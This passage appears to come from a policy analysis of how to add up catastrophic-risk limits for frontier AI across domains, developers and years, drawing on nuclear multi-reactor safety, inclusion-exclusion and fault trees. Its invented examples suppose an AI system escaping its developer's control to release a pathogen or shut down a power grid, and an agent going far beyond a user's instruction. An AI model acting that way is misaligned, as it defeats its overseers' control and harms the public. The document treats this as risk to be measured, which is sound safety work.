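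A limit at a single severity line avoids most of these difficulties. Because the regulator checks only one point, an owner gains nothing by merging activities whose highest points are at different severities. If two activities each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing at least 1,000 people, their combined chance is about 2 in 10,000, which uses up their whole combined allowance. A single line is crude, so a regulator could add a second, much lower limit for events that kill at least a million people. Some of the inconsistency would return, because one activity might be close to the first limit and another close to the second, but that seems a minor drawback for a rule that treats a pandemic as worse than an explosion.

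## How separate caps add up to a total

Separate caps imply a total, even if the regulator never calculated it. Each of the four illustrative caps allows a developer a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The total they allow depends on whether the catastrophes tend to happen in the same year, but it lies between two bounds that are easy to calculate.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

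Suppose a developer is exactly at its cap in all four domains, and picture 10,000 equally likely versions of next year. A biological catastrophe happens in one of them, a chemical catastrophe in one, and the same goes for cyber and autonomy. If these are four different versions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4 in 10,000. If all four catastrophes happen in the same version, it is only 1 in 10,000. No other arrangement gives a result outside this range, so

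largest single chance ≤ chance of at least one catastrophe ≤ sum of the chances.

The simplest assumption between the two extremes is independence, which means that a catastrophe in one domain makes a catastrophe in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a safe year is then the product of the chances that each domain stays safe. If the four chances are p₁ to p₄,

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄).

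For the four caps, the formula gives a total of 3.9994 in 10,000. Independent events this rare almost never coincide, so a regulator can add the caps with very little error. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula on a smaller scale, for an attacker who can get into a company's network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw.

How the risks are related matters more when they are larger. Four risks of 10% each give a total between 10% and 40%, and 34.4% if they are independent. Adding independent risks overstates the total because it counts a year with two catastrophes twice.

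*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that, without new measures against AI risks, 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the catastrophes always happened together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the experts' figure for the largest single risk. The 18 chances add up to at least 180%, so their sum gives no useful upper limit. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer a high one, because the outcomes are probably correlated. They also count a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass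 death.

### Expected deaths and frequencies

Expected deaths add up exactly, no matter how the catastrophes are related. If each of the four 10% events would kill 1,000 people, each domain contributes 100 expected deaths and the total is 400.

| How the four 10% risks are related | At least one | Two or more | All four | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 40% | 0% | 0% | 400 |
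| Independent | 34.4% | 5.2% | 0.01% | 400 |
| Always in the same year | 10% | 10% | 10% | 400 |

The last row has the lowest chance of any catastrophe and by far the highest chance of four at once. It would therefore count as the safest case under a limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe, although most governments would probably rather face one disaster at a time. The same pattern holds for the small caps. The chance of two or more catastrophes in a year is about 6 in 100 million if the four domains are independent, but 1 in 10,000 if the catastrophes always coincide, which is more than 1,600 times as high.

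Frequencies also add exactly, as long as each event belongs to only one domain. If cyberattacks kill 100 or more people three times in 10,000 years on average, and biological attacks do so twice, the combined frequency is five times in 10,000 years. An analyst can add two F-N curves by doing this at every number of deaths, even though adding the criterion lines causes problems. A regulator who states the caps as frequencies instead of probabilities can add them to get the exact total allowed, without knowing how the domains are related.

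Adding expected deaths gives the right total only if each domain's estimate allows for disasters in the others. A pandemic would kill more people if a cyberattack had shut down the hospitals, so a biologist who assumes working hospitals will underestimate the deaths.

### Two disasters below the severity line

Suppose a cyberattack and a chemical attack each kill 600 people in the same year. Together they kill 1,200, but neither reaches the severity line of 1,000 deaths, so neither counts toward any cap.

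This gap can be large. Suppose each of the four domains has a 10% yearly chance of an event that kills 600 people and no chance of anything worse. The developer complies with all four caps, but expected deaths are 240 a year, which is 600 times as many as the caps would allow from events that kill exactly 1,000. If the domains are independent, the chance that at least 1,200 people die in a given year is 5.2%.

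Replacing the four caps with one total limit leaves the gap open if that limit also counts only events above the threshold. To close it, the regulator would have to limit either the chance that all of a year's events together kill 1,000 people or the expected number of deaths.

California's SB 53 has this gap because it defines a catastrophe by the harm from a single incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the law has no provision for adding incidents together. The paper contrasts this with EU rules that require financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would group a hundred small attacks on hospitals if they all exploited the same flaw in a model's safeguards. The cyberattack and the chemical attack would still count as separate events.

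Smaller harms may also do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one, in which many lesser harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and unemployment have destroyed public trust. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

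The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate its probability. One objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected. The argument matters for risk limits even if nothing so extreme can happen. If earlier harms make a later blackout deadlier, specialists who each study one hazard in an otherwise healthy society will all underestimate the deaths, and adding their estimates will not correct the error.

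A second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh would have separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests instead that developers estimate the risk of single catastrophic events, while government regulators decide how much harm to society is acceptable. That division seems sensible for harms that build up across many companies, since no single developer has the data to estimate them.

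How much harm accumulates is still uncertain. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that focusing on vivid catastrophes leads people to overlook harms from everyday use. It compares AI with social media to find mechanisms worth studying, but does not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful.

### More developers, models and years

Each illustrative cap covers one developer for one year. The table shows how the permitted risk grows as more developers stay at their caps for more years. From the fourth row on, the figures are for a case in which the regulator caps each model separately and every developer has five models in use.

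| What the caps cover | Number of caps | Sum of the caps | At least one catastrophe, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain, one developer, one year | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Four domains | 4 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Ten developers | 40 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Five models each | 200 | 2% | 1.98% |
| Ten years | 2,000 | 20% | 18.1% |
| Fifty years | 10,000 | 100% | 63.2% |

In the last row, the public could expect an average of one catastrophe every fifty years even if every developer obeyed every cap. If each cap covered all of a developer's models together, the average for the same ten developers would be one every 250 years.

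Developers accept that total risk depends on all of them. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic, which describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind, which says its framework would protect society effectively only if other developers offered similar protection.

With several developers, the sum of the caps can even be too low. Suppose terrorists use one company's model to develop a weapon, but a competitor's model would have helped them just as much. Under the "but for" test, neither company caused the attack, because removing either model alone would not have prevented it. Each company could then honestly report a tiny risk, although the attack would have been impossible without AI. OpenAI's approach could have this problem because, as Anterola and colleagues note, it judges risk partly by what other developers do. A regulator could avoid the problem by asking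 whether the attack would have happened without any company's models and, if not, counting it against the developer whose model the attackers used.

### Several reactors on one site

Nuclear regulators have argued for decades about what happens to a limit when the number of sources grows. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, more than two-thirds of nuclear power plants have more than one reactor, and some have seven or eight. Yet most countries set limits for each reactor separately, as Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) show in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*. A common benchmark for *core damage*, in which the fuel overheats and is damaged, is no more than once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. But people who live near a plant bear the risk from all of its reactors.

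Analysts have estimated the combined risk for only a few sites. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (Fleming, 2011) describes a 1983 study of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which was supposed to have two reactors. A recent study by NRC staff covers an unnamed American plant with two nearly identical reactors, as it was in 2012 (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026, *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*). The third and fifth rows of the table show predictions calculated with simple arithmetic from the risk for one reactor.

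| Yearly chance of core damage | Seabrook | NRC study |
|---|---|---|
| One particular reactor | 2.3 in 10,000 | 1.25 in 10,000 |
| Both reactors, as estimated | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 77,000 |
| Both reactors, if independent | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 64 million |
| At least one reactor, as estimated | 4.3 in 10,000 | 2.4 in 10,000 |
| At least one reactor, by adding | 4.6 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 |

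Simple addition overstates the chance of at least one accident by only about 5% to 7%, because it counts double accidents twice. But double accidents are 600 to 800 times as likely as the assumption of independence predicts.

The main reason is earthquakes, which shake both reactors at once. They account for almost 90% of the double accidents in the Seabrook study and 53% in the NRC study. Fleming had not expected double accidents to matter much at Seabrook, because each reactor had its own emergency generators and most of its own equipment. He cautions that the study may have exaggerated the effect of earthquakes by assuming that any earthquake that broke a part in one reactor would break the same part in the other. The NRC study used a similar assumption, but Cooper and Kuritzky judged that it made little difference. Even if both studies overstated the likelihood of double accidents tenfold,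 such accidents would still be at least 60 times as likely as they would be if accidents at the two reactors were independent.

Two damaged reactors can also do more than twice the harm of one. For one type of severe release at Seabrook, doubling the amount of radioactive material made it about five times as likely that somebody would die of radiation sickness. Many people nearby would receive a dose just below the lethal level from one reactor but above it from two. Deaths from cancer would only double, because the analysts assumed that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose.

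Emergencies that happen together may also need the same equipment and staff. In a companion paper, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied an earthquake that damages a nuclear plant's reactors and the pools where it stores used fuel. Both would need the same portable pumps, water supplies and operators at about the same time. If both released radioactive material, a person living within ten miles would have about a 2 in 1,000 risk of fatal cancer, compared with 1 in 1,000 from the reactors alone. The scenario is so rare that it adds little to the plant's total risk. But a plan that relies on the same crew for each emergency may fail when several happen together.

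An AI developer may have a similar weakness. If it uses the same monitoring system and response team for biological misuse and cyberattacks, one breakdown could leave it unprotected against both. If the estimate for each domain assumes that the team is available, the estimates together will understate the chance of two disasters in one year.

Experts on reactor safety could agree that the risks should be added for some purposes but not for others. In its *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (2005), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards held that the agency's health goals logically apply to all the reactors on a site together, because the neighbors are exposed to all of them. NRC staff had proposed adding up only the risks from new reactors and ignoring the reactors already there.

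The committee disagreed about how to apply the limit on core damage to a proposed design that combined eight small reactors in a single package. Some members wanted to apply a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year to the whole package, which would leave each reactor about 1 in 800,000. Others wanted to allow each reactor the full 1 in 100,000, partly because a small reactor contains less radioactive material and can do less harm. The second view makes sense if the smaller harm offsets the larger number of reactors. That reasoning would be a poor argument for giving every AI model its own cap, because the illustrative caps apply to events of at least 1,000 deaths, whichever model causes them.

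The committee also wanted to bar new reactors from any site that already exceeded the health goals. Two members objected that a site could then keep several old reactors but could not add a safer new one. A total limit for the AI industry could similarly shut out a more careful newcomer if the existing developers had already used it up.

Nuclear regulators have still not settled whether to judge risk for a whole site or for each reactor. According to Gordon and colleagues, Britain judges a whole site's chance of an accident with 100 deaths, while South Korea gives each reactor a target for early deaths of 1 in 2 million a year for a person nearby. Someone living beside seven Korean reactors could therefore face seven times that risk even if every reactor met its target.

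### Caps without numbers

This arithmetic doesn't work for a capability threshold. Suppose three domains each have a cap of 1 in 10,000 and the fourth has only a rule about what a model can do. The first three can contribute at most 3 in 10,000 to the total, but the fourth could contribute almost any amount. Even if analysts once matched the threshold to a known risk, it would no longer correspond to that risk as soon as more criminals started using the model.

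Adding up the risk from several developers is just as hard. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model would be expected to cause. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's. A regulator who knew that both developers were within their own thresholds could not calculate the total risk by doubling one developer's.

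### Working back from a total

A regulator who starts with a total can reverse the calculation. If there are n domains with equal caps, the safe choice is

cap for each domain = total ÷ n.

This keeps the chance of at least one catastrophe within the total however the domains are related, provided the estimates are accurate. Independence would allow slightly higher caps:

cap for each domain = 1 − (1 − total)^(1/n).

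The table gives the results for a small total and a large one. The regulator would have three domains if it put biological and chemical hazards under one heading, and 24 is the number of risks that Saeri and colleagues used.

| Number of domains | Cap for a total of 1 in 10,000 | Cap for a total of 10% | The same, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 30,000 | 3.33% | 3.45% |
| 4 | 1 in 40,000 | 2.50% | 2.60% |
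| 8 | 1 in 80,000 | 1.25% | 1.31% |
| 24 | 1 in 240,000 | 0.42% | 0.44% |

For a total of 1 in 10,000, the caps are almost identical whether or not the formula assumes independence, so the assumption is hardly worth making. The number of domains affects the caps far more.

The shares don't have to be equal. Campos and colleagues describe the total as a budget that a developer can allocate across different capabilities. A developer that concentrates on coding might assign more of it to cyber risk and less to the other domains. A regulator can also divide the total among parts of an AI system instead of hazards. *CENTRY* (2026) splits a system's risk budget among its datasets, hardware and models, and proposes continually updating how much of the budget each has used. Either division keeps total risk within the limit if the shares add up to that limit and every source of risk belongs to one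 of them.

If the total covers the whole industry, the regulator has to divide it among developers as well as domains. With ten developers and four domains, a total of 1 in 10,000 leaves each developer 1 in 400,000 per domain. Adding an eleventh developer would reduce that to 1 in 440,000, and adding a fifth domain instead would reduce it to 1 in 500,000.

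## Pathways that fall into more than one domain

A total risk limit divides neatly among domains only if every possible catastrophe belongs to exactly one of them. The usual AI domains don't meet this condition because they describe different aspects of a catastrophe. "Biological" and "chemical" refer to what kills people, while "autonomy" refers to who or what is acting. "Cyber" may refer to the attack that does the damage or only to the way an attacker gets in.

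If an AI system escaped its developer's control and released a pathogen that killed 5,000 people, biologists would include the event in their risk estimate because the victims died of a disease. Specialists in loss of control would also include it because no human ordered the release. A regulator who added the two estimates would count one possible disaster twice. The same double counting can happen if criminals use a model to break into a chemical plant's controls and toxic gas reaches the nearest town, since the cyber and chemical teams both have good reason to include the attack.

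Better definitions would probably not remove the overlap, and some researchers want to keep it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of rare accidents. It classifies hazards by what an AI system can do, what the system knows, what it has access to and which part of the world it harms. These categories overlap on purpose, because real risks "often defy strict boundaries". Overlap is useful when the aim is to find hazards, because a scenario that fits several categories is harder to miss. The categories in California's SB 53 also overlap, since a model that carries out a cyberattack without human oversight may also be evading control. This causes no problem there because the law doesn't add the categories together.

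### One disaster or two

One cause can lead to two separate disasters, which is different from a single disaster that falls into two domains. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If thieves stole them, terrorists might use one copy to make a pathogen while criminals used another to attack hospitals. These disasters would have different victims, so the regulator should count both. A failed safeguard could also lead to several disasters, as could faster AI research, which might bring dangerous abilities in every domain before developers have safeguards ready.

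Adding the two risks gives the right expected number of disasters. But treating them as independent greatly understates the chance of both happening in one year, as it did in estimates of earthquake risk at nuclear plants with two reactors.

A common cause can still lead to double counting if a developer treats the cause as a domain of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research, alongside their thresholds for weapons. Faster research doesn't kill anyone by itself, so an analyst who estimated the chance that it leads to a catastrophe would mostly be counting catastrophes from pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control that other teams had already counted.

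One disaster can also trigger another. For example, a cyberattack could cause a blackout that kills thousands, and a chemical plant that loses power could then release gas that kills thousands more. Suppose the yearly chance of such a blackout is 4 in 100,000, and a quarter of these blackouts lead to a deadly gas release. Other causes add 2 in 100,000 to the chance of a release. The cyber team would report 4 in 100,000 and the chemical team 3 in 100,000, which sum to 7 in 100,000.

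That sum correctly gives the expected number of disasters in 100,000 years. But the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is only 6 in 100,000, because a release that follows a blackout happens in a year that already has a disaster. The sum therefore needs correcting only if the limit is on the chance of at least one disaster rather than on the number of disasters.

### Correcting the sum

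For a single event that belongs to two domains, the correction comes from a rule of probability theory known as *inclusion and exclusion*. For biological and autonomy risk,

total = biological + autonomy − shared,

where "shared" is the chance of an event that belongs to both domains.

A hypothetical developer's models might have a yearly chance of 8 in 100,000 of causing a biological catastrophe and 6 in 100,000 of causing an autonomy catastrophe. Each figure includes the same 3 in 100,000 from uncontrolled AI systems that use a pathogen. The simple sum of 14 counts this shared risk twice, so the true total is 8 + 6 − 3 = 11. If the regulator's total limit is 12 in 100,000, the developer would fail on the simple sum even though its true total is within the limit.

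Analysts can estimate the chance of a single disaster that falls into two domains only by looking at the pathways that lead to it. Multiplying the two domains' risks, as if they were independent, gives the chance of two separate disasters in the same year. The result is about 1 in 200 million, more than 6,000 times smaller than the real overlap.

The correction also gives the developer a reason to exaggerate the overlap. If the shared risk were really 1 in 100,000, the total would be 13 in 100,000 and the developer would fail. A regulator should therefore ask for a list of the shared pathways, with a risk estimate for each, before subtracting anything. Until then, it can use the simple sum as a cautious figure, because the true total is never higher.

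With three domains, the rule becomes

total = sum of the three risks − sum of the three pairwise overlaps + overlap of all three.

An AI system might escape control, hack into a laboratory and release a pathogen stored there. The simple sum counts this event three times, once in each domain. Subtracting the three pairwise overlaps removes it three times, so the last term adds it back once.

Suppose the developer also has a cyber risk of 5 in 100,000. Biological and autonomy risk still share 3 in 100,000, autonomy and cyber risk share 2, and biological and cyber risk share 1. Each overlap includes the same 1 in 100,000 from events in all three domains. The simple sum is 19, the pairwise overlaps add up to 6, and the true total is 19 − 6 + 1 = 14. Leaving out the last term would give 13, which is too low.

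The number of overlaps grows quickly with the number of domains. Four domains have six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four, so analysts would need to estimate eleven overlaps. The 24 risks in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues would have almost 17 million. It is much easier to put every pathway on one list, label it with all its domains, and add up the list.

### Where to put the shared risk

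A regulator with separate caps still has to decide which cap the shared risk counts against, even though it does not calculate a total. Suppose the invented developer has a cap of 7 in 100,000 in each of its two original domains. The table compares five ways to treat the shared risk of 3 in 100,000.

| Where the shared risk counts | Biological | Autonomy | Result with caps of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
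| Autonomy only | 5 | 6 | Passes both |
| Biological only | 8 | 3 | Fails biological |
| Half in each | 6.5 | 4.5 | Passes both |
| In full in both | 8 | 6 | Fails biological |
| Nowhere | 5 | 3 | Passes both |

The public faces a risk of 11 in 100,000 in every row. A developer that could choose would count the shared risk under autonomy, where it has more room below the limit.

A limit's scope has to include a rule for events that fall into more than one domain. The rule could depend on the first cause, the final means of harm, the actor, or the capability that the AI system contributes.

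| Rule | Uncontrolled AI system releases a pathogen | Criminals hack a chemical plant and release gas | Hackers steal a model and make a pathogen with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | Autonomy | Cyber | Cyber |
| Final means of harm | Biological | Chemical | Biological |
| Actor | Autonomy | Cyber or chemical | Cyber or biological |
| Capability | Autonomy or biological | Cyber | Biological |

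Classifying a pathway by its first cause encourages developers to stop trouble early, through better security and control. But chains of events have no obvious beginning, so a developer could pick whichever starting point suited it. For example, if an AI system's escape were traced back to a stolen password, it would count as a cyber risk instead of an autonomy risk.

The final means of harm is the easiest thing to check after a disaster, because investigators can usually tell what killed the victims. But assigning disasters to domains on that basis would leave almost none in the autonomy domain, because an uncontrolled AI system will often kill people by a method that belongs to another domain. A developer with poor control over its models could then easily stay under its autonomy cap.

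Classifying pathways by actor keeps the autonomy domain meaningful because it separates what AI systems do on their own from what people do with them. Anthropic's separate thresholds for weapons and misalignment roughly follow this division. When the actors are criminals, however, the rule doesn't determine whether a pathway belongs under cyber or chemical. It also gives developers a reason to blame users. If a user gives an AI agent a reckless instruction and the agent goes much further than the user intended, the developer can call the result misuse.

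Assigning each pathway to a domain by the capability it requires fits the tests that developers already run. But most pathways require several capabilities, so the developer could again choose the domain with the most room left under its limit.

For separate caps, it seems safer to count an event in full in every domain it belongs to. A developer then gains nothing by relabeling the event, and the biological cap covers every way a model could start an epidemic. For a limit on the total, the regulator should count the event once.

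The drawback is that the domain figures no longer add up to the total. If the regulator splits a total limit of 12 into two shares of 6 and counts the shared risk in both, the developer exceeds its biological share even though its total risk is only 11. The regulator can accept this extra strictness, or raise the shares once it has a good estimate of the overlap.

### Removing duplicates with a fault tree

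Engineers can use fault trees to avoid double counting systematically. They work backward from the disaster and note at each step whether several failures must happen together or any one of them is enough. By following every branch, they get a list of the combinations of failures that would cause the disaster.

They then delete repeated combinations from the list. They also delete any combination that contains a smaller one on the list, because the smaller one is enough to cause the disaster. Engineers call the remaining combinations *minimal cut sets*. If any failure in such a set does not happen, the rest cannot cause the disaster.

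The table applies this to the invented developer, whose biology and autonomy teams have each made a list. The chances are annual and expressed out of 100,000.

| Combination of failures | Team | Chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists seek a pathogen, and safeguards fail to stop a model from helping | Biology | 5 | Keep |
| Developer loses control of an AI system, and the system releases a pathogen | Biology | 3 | Keep |
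| Developer loses control of an AI system, and the system releases a pathogen | Autonomy | 3 | Delete as a repeat |
| The same, and staff are slow to notice | Autonomy | 1 | Delete as a special case |
| Developer loses control of an AI system, and the system shuts down a power grid | Autonomy | 3 | Keep |

All five rows add up to 15, and the three that remain add up to 11. Nobody had to decide whether the uncontrolled system with a pathogen was a biological or an autonomy risk.

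A fault tree also helps with common causes, because a failure that appears in several combinations has a single probability. Suppose the yearly chance of losing control of an AI system is 1 in 1,000. If that happens, the system has a 3% chance of releasing a pathogen and, independently, a 3% chance of shutting down the grid. Each disaster then has a yearly chance of 3 in 100,000, and the chance of both is 9 in 10 million. An analyst who treated the two disasters as unrelated would multiply 3 in 100,000 by itself and get a figure a thousand times too low for both. Counting the overlap once instead of twice lowers the total of 11 in 100,000 by only about 0.1 in 100,000.

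The method works only if the teams describe the same failure in the same terms. If the biologists write "hostile actor obtains pathogen" and the autonomy team writes "system acquires physical means of harm", people may not notice that both entries describe the same event. Someone has to read both lists and get the teams to agree on common terms before any calculation starts.

Wisakanto and colleagues include fault trees among their tools, mainly for tracing a harm back to its causes. They warn that the technique suits machines with separate parts and known failure rates better than AI systems, which may fail in ways the tree doesn't include. They see more promise for overlapping pathways in Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on other events, but say analysts still need simpler and more standardized ways to build these networks for AI.

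### How far the total falls when one risk disappears

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a way to compare risks without assigning each event to a single domain, which is to ask how far the total risk of existential catastrophe would fall if one risk disappeared. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. *A critique of The Precipice* faults the book for hardly estimating how easily each risk can be reduced, but calls its mathematics for combining risks "very solid".

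*Total existential risk*, a short reference entry, says the comparison assumes that catastrophes differ in probability but not much in severity. A limit with a single severity threshold makes the same simplification.

Ord's question has surprising answers when independent risks are large. Suppose humanity faced one danger with a 10% chance of ending civilization and another with a 90% chance. The total risk would be 91%. Removing the smaller danger would lower it by one percentage point, to 90%, while removing the larger would lower it by 81 points, to 10%. The larger danger is nine times as likely, but removing it would reduce the total risk 81 times as much.

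People find this hard to take into account. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% rather than 3.2%. In the paper's first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three such dangers. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive.

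Ord notes that the effect fades when the risks are small. At the illustrative caps, a regulator can ignore the effect and focus on single events that fall into several domains.

Such events have the opposite effect. In the invented example, preventing every biological catastrophe would lower the total by 8, from 11 to 3. Preventing every loss of control would lower it by 6, to 5. The two reductions add up to 14, more than the whole risk, because preventing either kind of catastrophe would also prevent the shared events. Our World in Data (2023) makes a similar point about health, using five imaginary people who died after exposure to hepatitis C, smoking or alcohol. If a death required both smoking and drinking, removing either would have prevented it, so the death counts toward both.

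Ord's measure is therefore useful for setting priorities but unsuitable for dividing up a total. It also depends on what would happen if a hazard were removed. An uncontrolled AI system that could not get a pathogen might attack a power grid instead, and the total would then fall by less than 8.

The measure also needs clear boundaries. Ord gives separate estimates for pandemics and unaligned AI, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds it unclear whether the AI estimate includes deliberate misuse or a slow loss of control. Readers would have to guess what Ord included to work out how much safer the world would be without unaligned AI.

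Ord's approach also works for common causes, which is perhaps its most useful feature for AI. Ord uses the term *risk factor* for anything that makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, such as war between great powers. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and thinks that ruling out such a war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, which is more than one percentage point.

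Theft of model weights could be a risk factor of this kind. If it added 2 in 100,000 to the yearly risk in each of four domains, and no catastrophe was counted in more than one domain, preventing theft would lower the total by 8 in 100,000, as much as preventing every biological catastrophe in the invented example. But each team would report theft as a fairly small part of its own risk, and a regulator who looked only at the domain caps could easily overlook it.

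### Pathways that no team assesses

Specialists can also make the opposite mistake, with each team leaving a shared pathway for the other to count. Biologists who test whether a model helps people make weapons may assume that the attacker is human. The autonomy team may test whether a model deceives its developer and leave anything involving pathogens to the biologists. In the invented example, the teams would then report 5 and 3, and a regulator with a total limit of 10 would approve a developer whose real risk is 11.

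Chains of events are especially easy to miss, because each team may assess only its own step and find it below the severity threshold.

Leaving out a pathway can be a much bigger error than counting it twice. With four domains, double counting can inflate the total at most fourfold, but an omitted pathway could be larger than all the others combined. This is a good reason to prefer rules that may count an event twice over rules that may leave it out.

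Wisakanto and colleagues criticize AI developers' safety policies for overlooking interactions between capabilities and between AI systems. They also say that assessment methods remain "siloed", so nobody notices risks that show up only in the combined evidence. They do not identify a particular catastrophe that a developer missed. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that most organizations still did not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, even though researchers had published more and more taxonomies of risk. A developer without such a list has little chance of finding the pathways that cross domains.

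Wisakanto and colleagues provide a workbook for finding interactions, with a grid that pairs each characteristic of an AI system with every other. For each pair, assessors ask whether the combination opens a new pathway to harm, makes a known one worse or changes its nature. Some dangers require three characteristics. An AI system might be able to plan a sophisticated attack only if it reasons well, knows a lot about cybersecurity and has privileged access to a computer network. There are too many groups of three to check them all, so Wisakanto and colleagues rely on known and imagined threats instead.

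The workbook avoids double counting by not adding risks. Assessors rate each scenario for severity and likelihood, convert the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9, and report the highest level. Unlike an average, the highest level does not hide the worst scenario, but ten scenarios at level 6 produce the same overall result as one. In the invented example, where the true total is 11, reporting only the larger domain would give 8 and simple addition would give 14. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single figure for a whole AI system loses important information, so they also show results by category. A regulator with a limit on total risk would still need another way to combine the scenarios.

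When Wisakanto and colleagues published the workbook in 2025, it was an early version in its first user tests, and they had not yet published case studies. Nobody knew then whether it finds pathways that separate teams miss.

A regulator who uses only four broad domains has a simpler option. It could require the developer to make a named person responsible for each combination of two or more domains, since there are only eleven and every one can be checked. The person responsible for biology and autonomy would then have to report an estimate for uncontrolled AI systems that use pathogens, even if the biology and autonomy teams each thought the other had covered it.

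## Whether estimates from different domains can be added

Even if a regulator counts every pathway only once, the total may mean very little. The biological figure might come from specialists' guesses about who would attempt an attack, the cyber figure from records of past losses, and the autonomy figure from arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. One team may also have made cautious assumptions and another realistic ones. Opponents of an aggregate limit can argue that the sum of such figures measures nothing, despite its apparent precision, and that a regulator would do better to check each domain by its own standards.

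Ziosi and colleagues treat combining risk estimates from different domains as an unsolved problem. Risk managers in other fields use several methods, from weighted sums to models of how the risks depend on each other, but there is little research on whether these methods work for frontier AI. Some of AI's harms are economic, some are physical, and some, such as privacy violations, are hard to measure at all. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create false precision, especially when people use it to compare domains. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable.

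If the limit is on the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people, estimates from different domains share a unit, but they still differ in method, quality and bias.

### Scores that cannot be added

Many existing frameworks for assessing AI combine risks, but their methods would not help with a limit on probability. Schmitz, Mock and colleagues (2024), in *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks*, compared twelve frameworks from around the world, which cover problems such as unfairness, unreliability and poor data protection. Most of the numbers in these frameworks are points that an assessor assigns to a verbal rating. In one framework, a system whose decisions have "little to no impact" on people's rights gets one point, and a system with a "moderate" impact gets two. Schmitz and colleagues found only three numerical rules for combining scores: take the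 highest, take the average, or add some scores and subtract others.

The choice of rule can reverse the result. The table gives invented scores for two developers on a scale from 0 to 9.

| Developer | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Autonomy | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If each level stands for a tenfold increase in risk, developer A is about 25,000 times as dangerous as developer B, even though B has the worse average score. Averaging or adding the scores is misleading because they are positions on a scale, not amounts of risk. Developer A could also lower its average by asking for an assessment in a fifth domain where its risk was negligible.

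More elaborate formulas have the same weakness. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for the EU's code of practice that combines a model's safety score, s, with its score on a general capability index, c:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

The user sets the weight, w. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if w is 0, about 57 if w is 0.5, and 40 if w is 1. Varying w is a reasonable way to explore how capability affects a comparison between models. But the score is not a probability at any value of w, so a regulator could not compare it with a limit of 1 in 10,000.

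### How nuclear analysts add faults, fires and earthquakes

Nuclear analysts routinely add the risks from hazards that have little in common, measuring each by how often it would cause core damage. They estimate how often each hazard would start trouble at the plant and multiply this by the chance that the plant's defenses then fail.

At a hypothetical nuclear plant, a pump fault might force the reactor to shut down once in 10 years, and the cooling systems might then fail in 1 case out of 5,000. Such faults would damage the core twice in 100,000 years. A strong earthquake might strike once in 5,000 years and destroy too much equipment to prevent core damage in 1 case out of 20, or once in 100,000 years. The first figure comes largely from operating records, while the second depends on geology and on judgments about how well pipes and cabinets withstand shaking. Analysts can still add the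 two because both are frequencies of core damage.

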